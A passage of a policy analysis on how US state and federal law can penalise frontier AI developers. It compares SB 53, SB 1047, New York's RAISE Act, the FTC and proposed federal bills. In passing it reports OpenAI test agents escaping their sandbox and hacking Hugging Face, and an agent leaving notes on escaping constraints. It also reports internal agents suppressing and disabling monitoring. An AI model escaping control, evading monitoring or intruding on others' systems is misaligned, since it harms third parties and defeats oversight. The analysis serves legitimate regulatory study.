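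Outsiders cannot easily tell which developers are above the computing threshold. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found only three models above it in estimates from May 2026 and concluded that the law would in practice cover just xAI and OpenAI. The law probably covers more developers than that. The estimates are incomplete because developers seldom publish how much computing they use, and Anthropic told California's legislature that the bill would govern "frontier AI developers like Anthropic". The state has the same difficulty as CSIS, because the figures that determine whether the law applies are in the developers' own records.

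A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it reduces that risk, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects the model's weights. It must also cover models that the company uses only internally, including the danger that one evades the company's oversight. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime carried out without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

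SB 53 leaves each developer to set its own standard for these precautions, and the state can punish a developer that breaks its standard. This makes sense when legislators do not know which precautions work, but developers that promise little risk less punishment. A developer can also withdraw a promise if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In February 2026, Anthropic could therefore drop its commitment to pause development without breaking the law, as long as it explained why.

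A large developer that launches a model must publish a report summarising its risk assessments and outside evaluators' role in them. It sends its assessments of models it uses internally to California's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, normally in summary form every three months. Frontier developers of any size must tell the same office about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

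Members of the public can also report incidents, but they cannot read the reports. SB 53 exempts the reports from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027. Confidentiality makes reporting less risky for a developer. It also means a report does little harm to the developer's reputation, so L, the loss beyond the fine, adds almost nothing to the deterrent unless the incident becomes public in some other way.

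Employees may know of a breach before anyone else. SB 53 forbids developers to silence or punish certain employees who tell the attorney general, federal authorities or their managers about a violation, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to employees who use it. If an employee sues over a dismissal and shows that the report contributed to it, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

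These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer at OpenAI who saw agents reaching the internet in May 2026 might not have qualified. California's general whistleblower law would still have protected the engineer for reporting that the company was breaking the law.

California's legislature did not create a specialist regulator. The legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53* (2025) estimates that the Office of Emergency Services might need a few million dollars a year, and the state's Department of Justice at least a few hundred thousand if it hired people to bring cases. The department's share would pay for perhaps one or two lawyers. The Office of Emergency Services reviews the reports it receives, but SB 53 gives it no power to test a model, inspect a company or impose a penalty.

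### A million dollars per violation

Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and is capped at $1 million per violation. OpenAI takes in $1 million in revenue every ten and a half minutes, and Anthropic every six and a half. The smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer, with revenue of just over $500 million a year, takes in that amount in less than 18 hours.

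Amendments in September 2025 cut the bill's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, dropped a plan for independent audits from 2030 and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to the California Legislature. Business groups still called the penalty excessive for what might be a paperwork error. They also wanted developers to have at least 60 days to correct a breach before facing enforcement. The best model usually stays in the lead for about seven weeks, so under that proposal a developer could have sold a non-compliant model for that whole time and then corrected the breach without paying a penalty. The enacted law has no such period.

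SB 53 does not define what counts as one violation, so the maximum penalty depends on how a court counts. Suppose the hypothetical developer from the first section breaks its own framework by skipping its $200 million safeguard. It can lose at most $1 million if the court counts one violation, or $49 million after seven weeks if the court counts each day the model is on sale without the safeguard. The larger figure is about a quarter of the saving. The expected maximum penalty would equal the saving at 200 violations if detection were certain, or at 2,000 if the chance of detection were one in ten.

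Counting each customer as a separate violation would easily produce those numbers, but it fits poorly with a duty to follow a plan, because a developer that skips a test has skipped it once, however many people later use the model. Prosecutors could more easily argue for one violation per broken commitment, which might bring the penalty in a serious case to $5 million or $10 million.

Newsom had vetoed a tougher bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener, in 2024. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would have capped penalties at 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 per cent for later ones. According to CSIS, it covered models that had needed at least $100 million of computing power, so the caps would have started at $10 million and $30 million.

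| Law and violation | Maximum penalty for a model trained with $1 billion of computing | Time OpenAI takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, each violation | $1 million | 10.5 minutes |
| SB 1047, first violation | $100 million | 18 hours |
| SB 1047, later violation | $300 million | 2.2 days |

The hypothetical developer would still have gained by breaking SB 1047 once, even if the state were certain to catch it. For a repeat offence, the expected penalty would have exceeded the $200 million cost of a safeguard if the chance of detection was above two thirds. The vetoed bill's penalty cap would also have risen with a developer's training spending, while SB 53's $1 million cap shrinks relative to revenue every month.

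SB 1047's penalties would have applied only if a violation hurt someone, damaged or misappropriated property, or created an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that only failed to publish a document would have avoided them, but it can be fined under SB 53. SB 1047 was much stronger against dangerous conduct, partly because of its fines and partly because it let the attorney general seek damages and an injunction (a court order to do something or stop doing it). Under SB 53 the attorney general can seek only the civil penalty, so a developer that pays it can keep selling the model.

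### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation of violating SB 53 came less than six weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its safety framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of releasing the model without the safeguards the framework required.

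OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving the company, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. OpenAI replied that GPT-5.3-Codex did not need these safeguards. In a safety report published with the model, it said they are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. The company admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and presented the report as a clarification.

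OpenAI's reading has some logic, since a model that can work alone only briefly has fewer chances to carry out a deception. But SB 53 already lets a developer change its framework by publishing the new version with reasons. If a developer can instead announce a narrower reading on launch day, its duty to follow the framework constrains it very little. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have settled any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous.

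Even on its own reading, OpenAI had to be right that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It based that judgement on its internal experts' opinions and on proxy tests, which measure something related to the ability. It said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. This makes the company's confidence harder to accept without seeing the test results, though it does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy.

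SB 53 excuses a false statement about compliance if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time, but this exception does not cover the separate offence of failing to follow the framework. A court could therefore accept that OpenAI sincerely misread its own framework and still impose a penalty, presumably a smaller one.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, and no penalty over the release is known. The maximum penalty for a single violation would have equaled at most 26 minutes of OpenAI's revenue at the time. The state could easily spend more than $1 million arguing in court about what a technical document means. A ruling would still be valuable because every other developer would learn how strictly courts read these frameworks.

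The complaint shows how SB 53 can make violations more likely to be detected at almost no public expense. The Midas Project found the alleged breach by comparing what OpenAI had promised with what it reported about the model, both of which the law requires large developers to publish. Outsiders cannot sue over a breach, however, because only the attorney general can. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, thought a violation would be especially embarrassing because the law lets a company choose and change its own safety plan, and requires only that the company follow the plan and be honest about it.

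### Why OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face attack

SB 53's reporting duty covers four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or bodily injury, one after someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and the other after the developer loses control of a model. A third covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which has thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's agents took over servers and copied private code at Hugging Face, but nobody was hurt and no damage on that scale is known.

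The remaining category covers incidents in which a model uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to get round controls or monitoring. Such an incident counts even if it causes no harm, but it must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk and happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". This exclusion applies only to the deception category, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not to elicit deception of the developer. The exclusion is therefore narrower than KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* suggests when it reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

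The state could therefore argue that the exclusion did not apply. It would still have to prove that the agents had deceived OpenAI, rather than merely escaped through a flaw the company had overlooked. The multistate letter described below cites press reports that one agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints. Such notes might support the state's argument, but a prosecutor would probably hesitate to rest a case on them for a $1 million penalty.

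A later discovery at OpenAI fits the category better. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the company reported in early October that agents in internal use had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Because these agents were doing work inside the company, the exclusion for evaluations would be a weak defence. It is debatable whether the discovery also demonstrated a greater risk of catastrophe. Reports of such incidents to the Office of Emergency Services are confidential, so the public cannot tell whether OpenAI sent one.

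The California Legislature had narrowed these definitions itself. Its analysis lists a September 2025 amendment that limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that cause harm. This spared developers from reporting every near miss, but it also removed the reports that would be most useful for prevention, since an AI agent's harmless escape can warn the state of a harmful one later.

SB 1047 would have handled timing better. Its 72-hour deadline began when a developer learned of a safety incident or learned enough to reasonably believe one had occurred. The alert of 27 June, about agents moving around OpenAI's network, might have started the 72 hours more than three weeks before the company connected its agents with Hugging Face. SB 53 counts from discovery, so it shares a weakness with the EU deadlines, which is that a company can avoid reporting incidents by not looking for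 them.

OpenAI could still have violated SB 53 in July without having to report anything. If it promised secure testing in its framework and did not keep that promise, it may have broken its duty to follow the framework. If it told the public that its tests were under control when they were not, it may have made a misleading statement about its management of catastrophic risk.

### What the attorneys general used instead

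On 3 August 2026, thirteen days after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, attorneys general from fifteen states, including Iowa, Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania, wrote to its chief executive, Sam Altman. Their letter mentions possible violations of consumer-protection and data-privacy laws (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). These laws are broad enough to cover a new kind of incident, and attorneys general already have lawyers who know how to use them.

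The letter lists eleven kinds of material that OpenAI should keep, including its records of earlier intrusions, the agents' notes and any concerns people had raised about how it ran its tests. It also warns that a court could sanction OpenAI for losing evidence if a case followed. Sending such a letter is useful because it takes few resources and protects the evidence while an understaffed authority decides what to do.

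The fifteen also asked OpenAI to stop all tests that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show that it ran them safely. The request had no legal force by itself. Complying with it indefinitely could have made the public less safe, because OpenAI would not have learned what its models can do. Asking OpenAI to isolate the tests properly and monitor them constantly would have addressed the danger more directly.

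California acted later but went further. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month. His office's announcement of the subpoena, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), describes a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks at OpenAI, including those that arise while it develops and tests models.

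OpenAI became a for-profit company in 2025 under a restructuring tied to an agreement with Bonta. His office told OpenAI in early 2026 that it was still watching how the company kept its products safe, according to Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*, which relays his interview with Reuters. An agreement with a single company can be more useful than a general statute if it contains specific safety promises, because the $1 million cap in SB 53 applies only to penalties under that act. However, Bonta's eventual lawsuit rests on two claims under general law.

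Bonta filed the lawsuit on 16 November 2026, 118 days after OpenAI's announcement and about seven weeks after the subpoena. By then the European Commission had sent questions but had not opened proceedings, which is the comparable step because a lawsuit only begins a case. California reached that stage first, without an office dedicated to frontier models. The complaint lists eight lawyers besides Bonta, though Mediafax reports that his office is building its own expertise through a programme on AI oversight.

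The first claim uses the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI misled its customers and the public. The state argues that OpenAI promised secure test environments and close monitoring, but broke its own internal policies and missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. The claim does not depend on anyone's death or on $1 billion in damage.

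A company could reduce its exposure to such a claim by promising less. But SB 53, which the complaint's title page does not cite, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, so they cannot avoid the risk of a misleading statement by staying silent. Breaches of other statutes can also count as "unlawful" practices under the Unfair Competition Law, so the state may be able to use a developer's breach of its framework to obtain remedies that SB 53 lacks.

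The second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, which in California means something harmful that affects a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI could answer that tests of hacking ability protect the public. That would be a good defence of testing in general but a weaker one for continuing this test after the June alert. A judge could order better safeguards without banning the tests.

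The state asks for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, which the foundation controls. Each violation could therefore cost them $5,000 together. That is 0.5 per cent of the maximum under SB 53, but a court may be able to count far more violations. The table shows how the total penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. The first three rows use reported figures for the incidents, and the last assumes a round number of misled customers.

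| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum for both defendants | Time OpenAI takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control that OpenAI reported to the state | 80 | $400,000 | 4 minutes |
| Each agent in the Hugging Face attack | 700 | $3.5 million | 37 minutes |
| Each action the agents took in the attack | 17,000 | $85 million | 15 hours |
| Each customer misled about safety | 1 million | $5 billion | 5 weeks |

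The penalty in the last row is more than ten thousand times the penalty in the first, for the same conduct by OpenAI. The last row fits a claim about misleading statements, because each customer who relied on one was arguably deceived separately. The state would have to show that the statements reached those customers, and a judge might be unwilling to impose a sum so far out of proportion to the harm. OpenAI's lawyers still cannot rule out such a penalty, so the company has a reason to settle that it would not have under SB 53.

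The other remedies may matter more than the penalties. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Those profits would be hard to calculate, since OpenAI never sold the prototype that did most of the damage. An order on testing would be easier to define and could cover future models, including those that are never sold.

Incidents are hard to detect even with a subpoena. The California Attorney General's Office complains that OpenAI supplied mostly public information, along with redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. This is the company's own count, and it does not mean that agents attacked outsiders 80 times. It is still the best indication so far of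 how small a share of such events the public hears about. A lawsuit should help, because a judge can order the company to produce what it has withheld.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general, published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. The objection has some merit, since Anthropic's models also entered other organisations' systems. But OpenAI's agents did more damage, and the company had more warning. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

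### Proposals to strengthen the law

OpenAI asked for a tougher SB 53 in August, although it had not supported the bill before Newsom signed it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI was the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law. It wanted developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development.

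OpenAI defined a serious incident as conduct that "could" get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The word "could" would include near misses, which current law mostly leaves out. The Hugging Face attack would clearly qualify, because the agents got past security and copied private code. The takeover of the German wiki probably would not, because the agents stole nothing confidential. A definition based on whether an agent had left its authorised environment would cover both incidents and be easier to apply.

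Calvin welcomed the request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to many policymakers. Sceptics thought OpenAI stood to gain from the publicity, since the company could present its unreleased models as frighteningly capable and take credit for restraint. Both views may be right. The proposal would improve detection, but the changes The Next Web describes would not alter the $1 million cap. They were also proposed with only days left in the legislative session.

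Newsom separately issued an executive order to speed up oversight. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that the order calls for research into a "kill switch" for AI agents that escape control. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, which CSIS notes was among the bill's most controversial provisions. The research does not yet bind anyone, but it could help legislators judge whether a shutdown requirement is practical for agents that may have copied themselves elsewhere.

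States can also use private inspectors to make up for a small public staff. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and certified developers would gain some protection from lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Certification could make it more likely that someone finds a fault before launch, but the legal protection would reduce what the developer loses if the certifier misses it. The public would benefit only if the certifiers were strict, and developers would have an incentive to choose lenient ones.

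AB 1405 would create a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A register can expose bad auditors, but it does not create work for auditors. SB 53 requires developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but a developer can comply by disclosing that it used none.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. CSIS reports that the final version uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. It omits the whistleblower protections and outside audit requirement that appeared in earlier drafts.

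The negotiations also cut the maximum penalties by 90 per cent. The bill that the legislature passed allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one, while the amended act allows up to $1 million and $3 million. OpenAI earns $3 million in about half an hour. The higher cap for repeat offenders improves on California's flat rate, but neither sum is large enough to affect whether a company of that size delays a launch.

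New York's more important contribution is a staffed office for frontier AI, which the amended act sets up in the Department of Financial Services, the regulator of banks and insurers. Developers pay for the office through fees, so it does not have to compete with schools and hospitals for money each year. Unlike California's disaster agency, the department has experience examining large companies over long periods, though its examiners will need to learn about AI. The attorney general still has to go to court for penalties.

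Developers have had to register with the state since November 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to WXXI News' *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026) and Mondaq. Registration partly solves the problem of the secret computing threshold, because a company has to declare that the law covers it. If a company doesn't register, the office can ask whether the law covers it, and a false answer is easier to punish than a poor risk assessment.

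Illinois has kept the outside audits that California and New York dropped. Its SB 315 requires developers to commission an independent audit every year from 2028. The table compares the four bills' methods for detecting violations.

| Bill | Deadline for reporting an incident | Independent audits | Whistleblower protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed) | 72 hours | Every year from 2026 | Yes, including contractors |
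| SB 53, California | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | None required | Yes, for some employees |
| RAISE Act, New York | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | None required | No |
| SB 315, Illinois | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Every year from 2028 | Yes |

New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, which leaves them less time to prepare their account than California's 15 days. The shorter deadline helps only if the event is serious enough to report, and CSIS finds that all the current state bills define catastrophe by very high casualties or very large losses. Audits do not depend on a catastrophe, so an auditor with access to OpenAI's records in the summer of 2026 could have found the May and June warnings even if Hugging Face had never noticed the attack.

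Annual audits are slow for this market. At the recent pace, the best model changes about seven times between audits, so an auditor will often find a fault in a model that is no longer the best. The delay matters less if the fault is in the company's habits, such as ignoring alerts or interpreting its framework loosely, because these carry over to the next model. The auditor's report can also save a small public office months of work, if the auditor is independent enough to record what it finds.

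Frontier developers mostly use the same safety procedures nationwide, so an audit for Illinois could also reveal breaches of California's law. That would give California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, evidence he currently has to subpoena. Illinois would then be detecting violations, New York would be providing permanent staff, and California would have the attorney general most willing to sue, but SB 53 would still cap the penalty at $1 million per violation.

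## The US federal government: an inquiry, a voluntary accord and pressure on other enforcers

Congress could replace California's $1 million cap with a national penalty of any size, but as of early December 2026 it was not known to have passed a safety law for frontier developers. Senators left Washington before the November elections without advancing a comprehensive AI package, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Developers must still obey general federal laws, most of which Congress wrote to address other problems.

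| Federal body | What it can enforce against a developer | Can it demand information? | Can a first breach bring a fine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Ban on unfair or deceptive practices | Yes | Usually not |
| Department of Justice | Computer-crime and fraud laws | Yes | Yes, but it must usually prove intent |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Ban on misleading investors | Yes | Yes |
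| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Nothing | No | No |

The SEC has mattered more since Anthropic sold shares to the public in November. If the company had told investors that its test environments were secure while knowing they were not, the SEC could seek a penalty for a first offence. But securities law protects investors, so a developer can comply by describing a danger honestly without removing it.

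### An agency that seldom fines first offenders

The FTC is the closest thing to a federal regulator of frontier developers. It enforces a 1938 ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", which is broad enough to cover products nobody had imagined then. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits.

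Either test could apply to OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI had promised customers closer monitoring than it carried out, the FTC could call the promise deceptive, much as California does in its lawsuit. The FTC could also call the testing unfair, because Hugging Face could not avoid an attack by a test it did not know about. OpenAI would probably answer that the injury was small and that everyone benefits from learning what its models can do.

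Winning such a case would not normally lead to a fine. The FTC can seek civil penalties mainly when a company breaks an existing order or a specific rule, or knowingly does something the commission has already found unlawful in another case. It has no rule on testing AI models. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court also ended the agency's quickest way to recover money for consumers, leaving it with a slower one.

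A first case therefore usually ends in an order, often a negotiated one, that forbids the conduct and may require outside assessments for up to 20 years. The maximum penalty for breaking an order was $53,088 per violation at the rate set in January 2025. OpenAI earns that in about 33 seconds, but violations can be counted by the day or by the customer, so the total can be expensive. Facebook accepted an FTC order on privacy in 2012 and agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 for breaking it. At the recent pace, the best AI model would change about fifty times in the seven years between that order and the penalty.

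In the inequality from the first section, F is close to zero for a developer that is not yet under an order. The threat comes from L, which here includes the burden of two decades under an order. An order would also raise F for every later model, so it could matter more than a modest fine.

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. It had opened the inquiry that summer (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*). A senior official told ABC News that the agency was looking into allegations of unfair or deceptive acts and could issue formal demands for information (The Pulse of NH, *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). The commission had not said whether it had found a violation or what action might follow (Keith,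 *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, 2026). It is not known to have brought a case since.

The inquiry had new material by then. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had unexpectedly interacted with several government websites, including those of the SEC and the Census Bureau. The company said the models had reached only public information. Such an incident is awkward for a consumer-protection agency because it is hard to identify an injured consumer.

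The FTC is also shrinking. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told Congress in May 2025 that it had begun the fiscal year with 1,315 employees and aimed to have about 1,100, a cut of 16 per cent. Its budget request for 2026 was $383.6 million, about $42 million less than the year before and less than Anthropic takes in over two days. The FTC has to police mergers, scams and privacy across the whole economy with that budget.

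Its independence is also in doubt. President Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, and in September 2026 he called warnings about the dangers of AI a "hoax". An agency that depends on his approval may be reluctant to bring a case based on those dangers. But it did open the inquiry, and a case about broken promises to customers would not depend on whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

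### A testing centre that developers can refuse

Most of the government's expertise in advanced AI is in another agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. It evaluates models and writes voluntary guidelines. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release.

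Those agreements depend on the companies' consent. The centre cannot compel a developer to hand over a model, delay a launch or pay a penalty. Congress has not formally authorised the centre, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports, so a later administration could close it without changing any law.

The institute has also had little money. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in 2024, which would pay for about 40 people at $250,000 each, including overheads. The House draft that FedScoop describes would authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. That could pay for a larger staff than the UK's AI Security Institute had in 2025, although authorising money does not oblige Congress to provide it.

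In early June 2026 Trump signed an executive order asking developers for early access to their models. The resulting pre-release review is voluntary. In August, Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators complained that the administration had responded haphazardly to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI and used opaque standards for judging national security risks (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

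A company may fear unpredictable intervention but cannot learn from it which precaution to take. A developer that cannot predict what the White House will object to may spend money on good relations with officials instead of on safer testing.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) quotes the accord's four parts.

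Each company promises to monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. It must ensure that the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator then assesses the same controls. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the fixes.

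Some of the accord's terms are stricter than existing law. The accord covers models in training, so it avoids the argument over whether the EU's AI Act applies to a prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell. Unlike most of California's reporting duty, the promise about hacking has no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount. OpenAI and Anthropic would both have broken that promise in July if they had signed the accord in June. The internal team's job also addresses one of OpenAI's worst failures that summer, its decision to continue the test after the June alert.

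The accord sets no fine for a breach. Asked whether it was binding, Trump said it was "morally" binding. Reports under the commitments go to the company's own board and do not have to be published or given to an authority. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

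A company that openly ignored the accord could still face a deception claim. It has told the public it is committed to outside audits, and if it never hired an auditor, the FTC or a state attorney general could call that statement deceptive. The case would be harder to make if the company had hired an undemanding auditor. Either enforcer would also have to show that the promise mattered to customers, and the company would point out that House Speaker Mike Johnson had described the accord as voluntary standards and expectations.

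Meta's signature suggests that the accord places little burden on companies, because Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, which is also voluntary but is tied to a binding law. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord's commitments "a significant positive step".

The administration has several arguments for this approach. Trump said in September that existing authorities already gave the government adequate tools to regulate and prosecute technology companies. Johnson said that Congress could not rush AI legislation, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The White House also fears that heavy regulation would make the United States lose its lead over China. The accord says, however, that writing these steps into law may make sense as the technology develops.

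The strongest argument for the voluntary accord is speed. Six companies agreed to outside audits a little over two months after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, while the AI Act took three years to pass. Companies can also revise a voluntary standard in weeks, which helps because nobody yet knows which tests are best.

Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii disagrees. He told Grube (2026), in *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*, that agents were already escaping and causing real harm, and that the companies developing the technology should not regulate it. Uncertainty about tests is not a strong objection to his view, because Congress could require an audit by law and let the auditor choose the tests, or punish a company for breaking a plan it wrote itself, as California does. Trump's claim about existing powers is weak in the case of the FTC, which usually cannot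 fine a first offender.

The accord also has no penalty for signatories that break it. Such a penalty was the essential part of the voluntary agreements in Han, Lenaerts and colleagues' model.

### What the Schatz and Warner bill would cost a developer

On the day of the signing, Schatz and two other Democrats, Mark Warner of Virginia and Andy Kim of New Jersey, tried to get a binding law through the Senate. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act would create an AI safety board under the Commerce Department and require developers to share new models with the government before releasing them. The penalty would be up to $250,000 per violation per day.

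OpenAI earns $250,000 in about two and a half minutes and Anthropic in just over a minute and a half. Because a daily penalty grows, it is better than California's if a court there counts only one violation. But even if the authority caught a single violation on the first day, the violation would have to last 800 days to cost as much as the hypothetical developer's $200 million safeguard. The table compares the bill with other federal proposals, taking seven weeks as the usual time a model stays the best.

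| Proposal | Penalty | One violation lasting seven weeks | Time OpenAI takes to earn the stated penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure A.I. Development Act (Warner) | At least $100,000 a day | At least $4.9 million | 1 minute |
| AI Risk Management and Security Act (Schatz, Warner and Kim) | Up to $250,000 per violation per day | Up to $12.3 million | 2.6 minutes |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | At least $1 million a day | At least $49 million | 10.5 minutes |
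| Great American AI Act (House draft) | $1 million per violation | $1 million if counted once | 10.5 minutes |

The figures for the House draft come from the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, and the rest come from two bill trackers, PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* and Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Two of the figures are minimum fines, which are useful against a very rich company because they prevent a lenient court from reducing the penalty to almost nothing.

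None of the stated amounts comes near $33 million, a rough estimate of what one day's delay would cost OpenAI. Under the Schatz and Warner bill, a developer would need to commit 132 violations at once for the daily penalty to reach that figure. Warner's earlier bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency their model weights at least 21 days before launch. If a finished model had to wait three weeks, the delay would cost about $690 million, while the minimum fine for selling it unlawfully for seven weeks would be $4.9 million. The delay would be shorter if the agency examined the model while the developer was still testing it.

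A power to stop a launch would do more than any of these fines. The Frontier Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk". A company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties. But the threshold is high, and the secretary would have to be willing to act against a company that the president regards as a national asset.

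Neither house is known to have passed any of these bills. Warner asked the Senate to pass his and Schatz's bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Ted Cruz of Texas objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). One objection is weak evidence of how a full vote would go. Warner promised to keep trying, but expected Congress to be away until after the elections on 3 November.

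A Republican proposal had failed in the same way two weeks earlier. John Kennedy of Louisiana wanted developers to build an emergency "kill switch" into advanced models and keep control of it themselves. Rand Paul of Kentucky objected that such an open-ended requirement might cover search engines and medical software, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul offered a committee to study the problem, but this did not satisfy Kennedy, who expected it to cause more delay.

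The more serious negotiations involved Cruz, the Senate majority leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They discussed a duty of care, under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test its products (Reuters story in Ya Libnan, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). The talks had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Senators from both parties had meanwhile proposed a narrower bill that would make the FTC enforce disclosure duties (Gold, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, 2026). The bill would add to the work of a shrinking agency, though checking whether a company has published something takes little expertise.

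### Attempts to override the states

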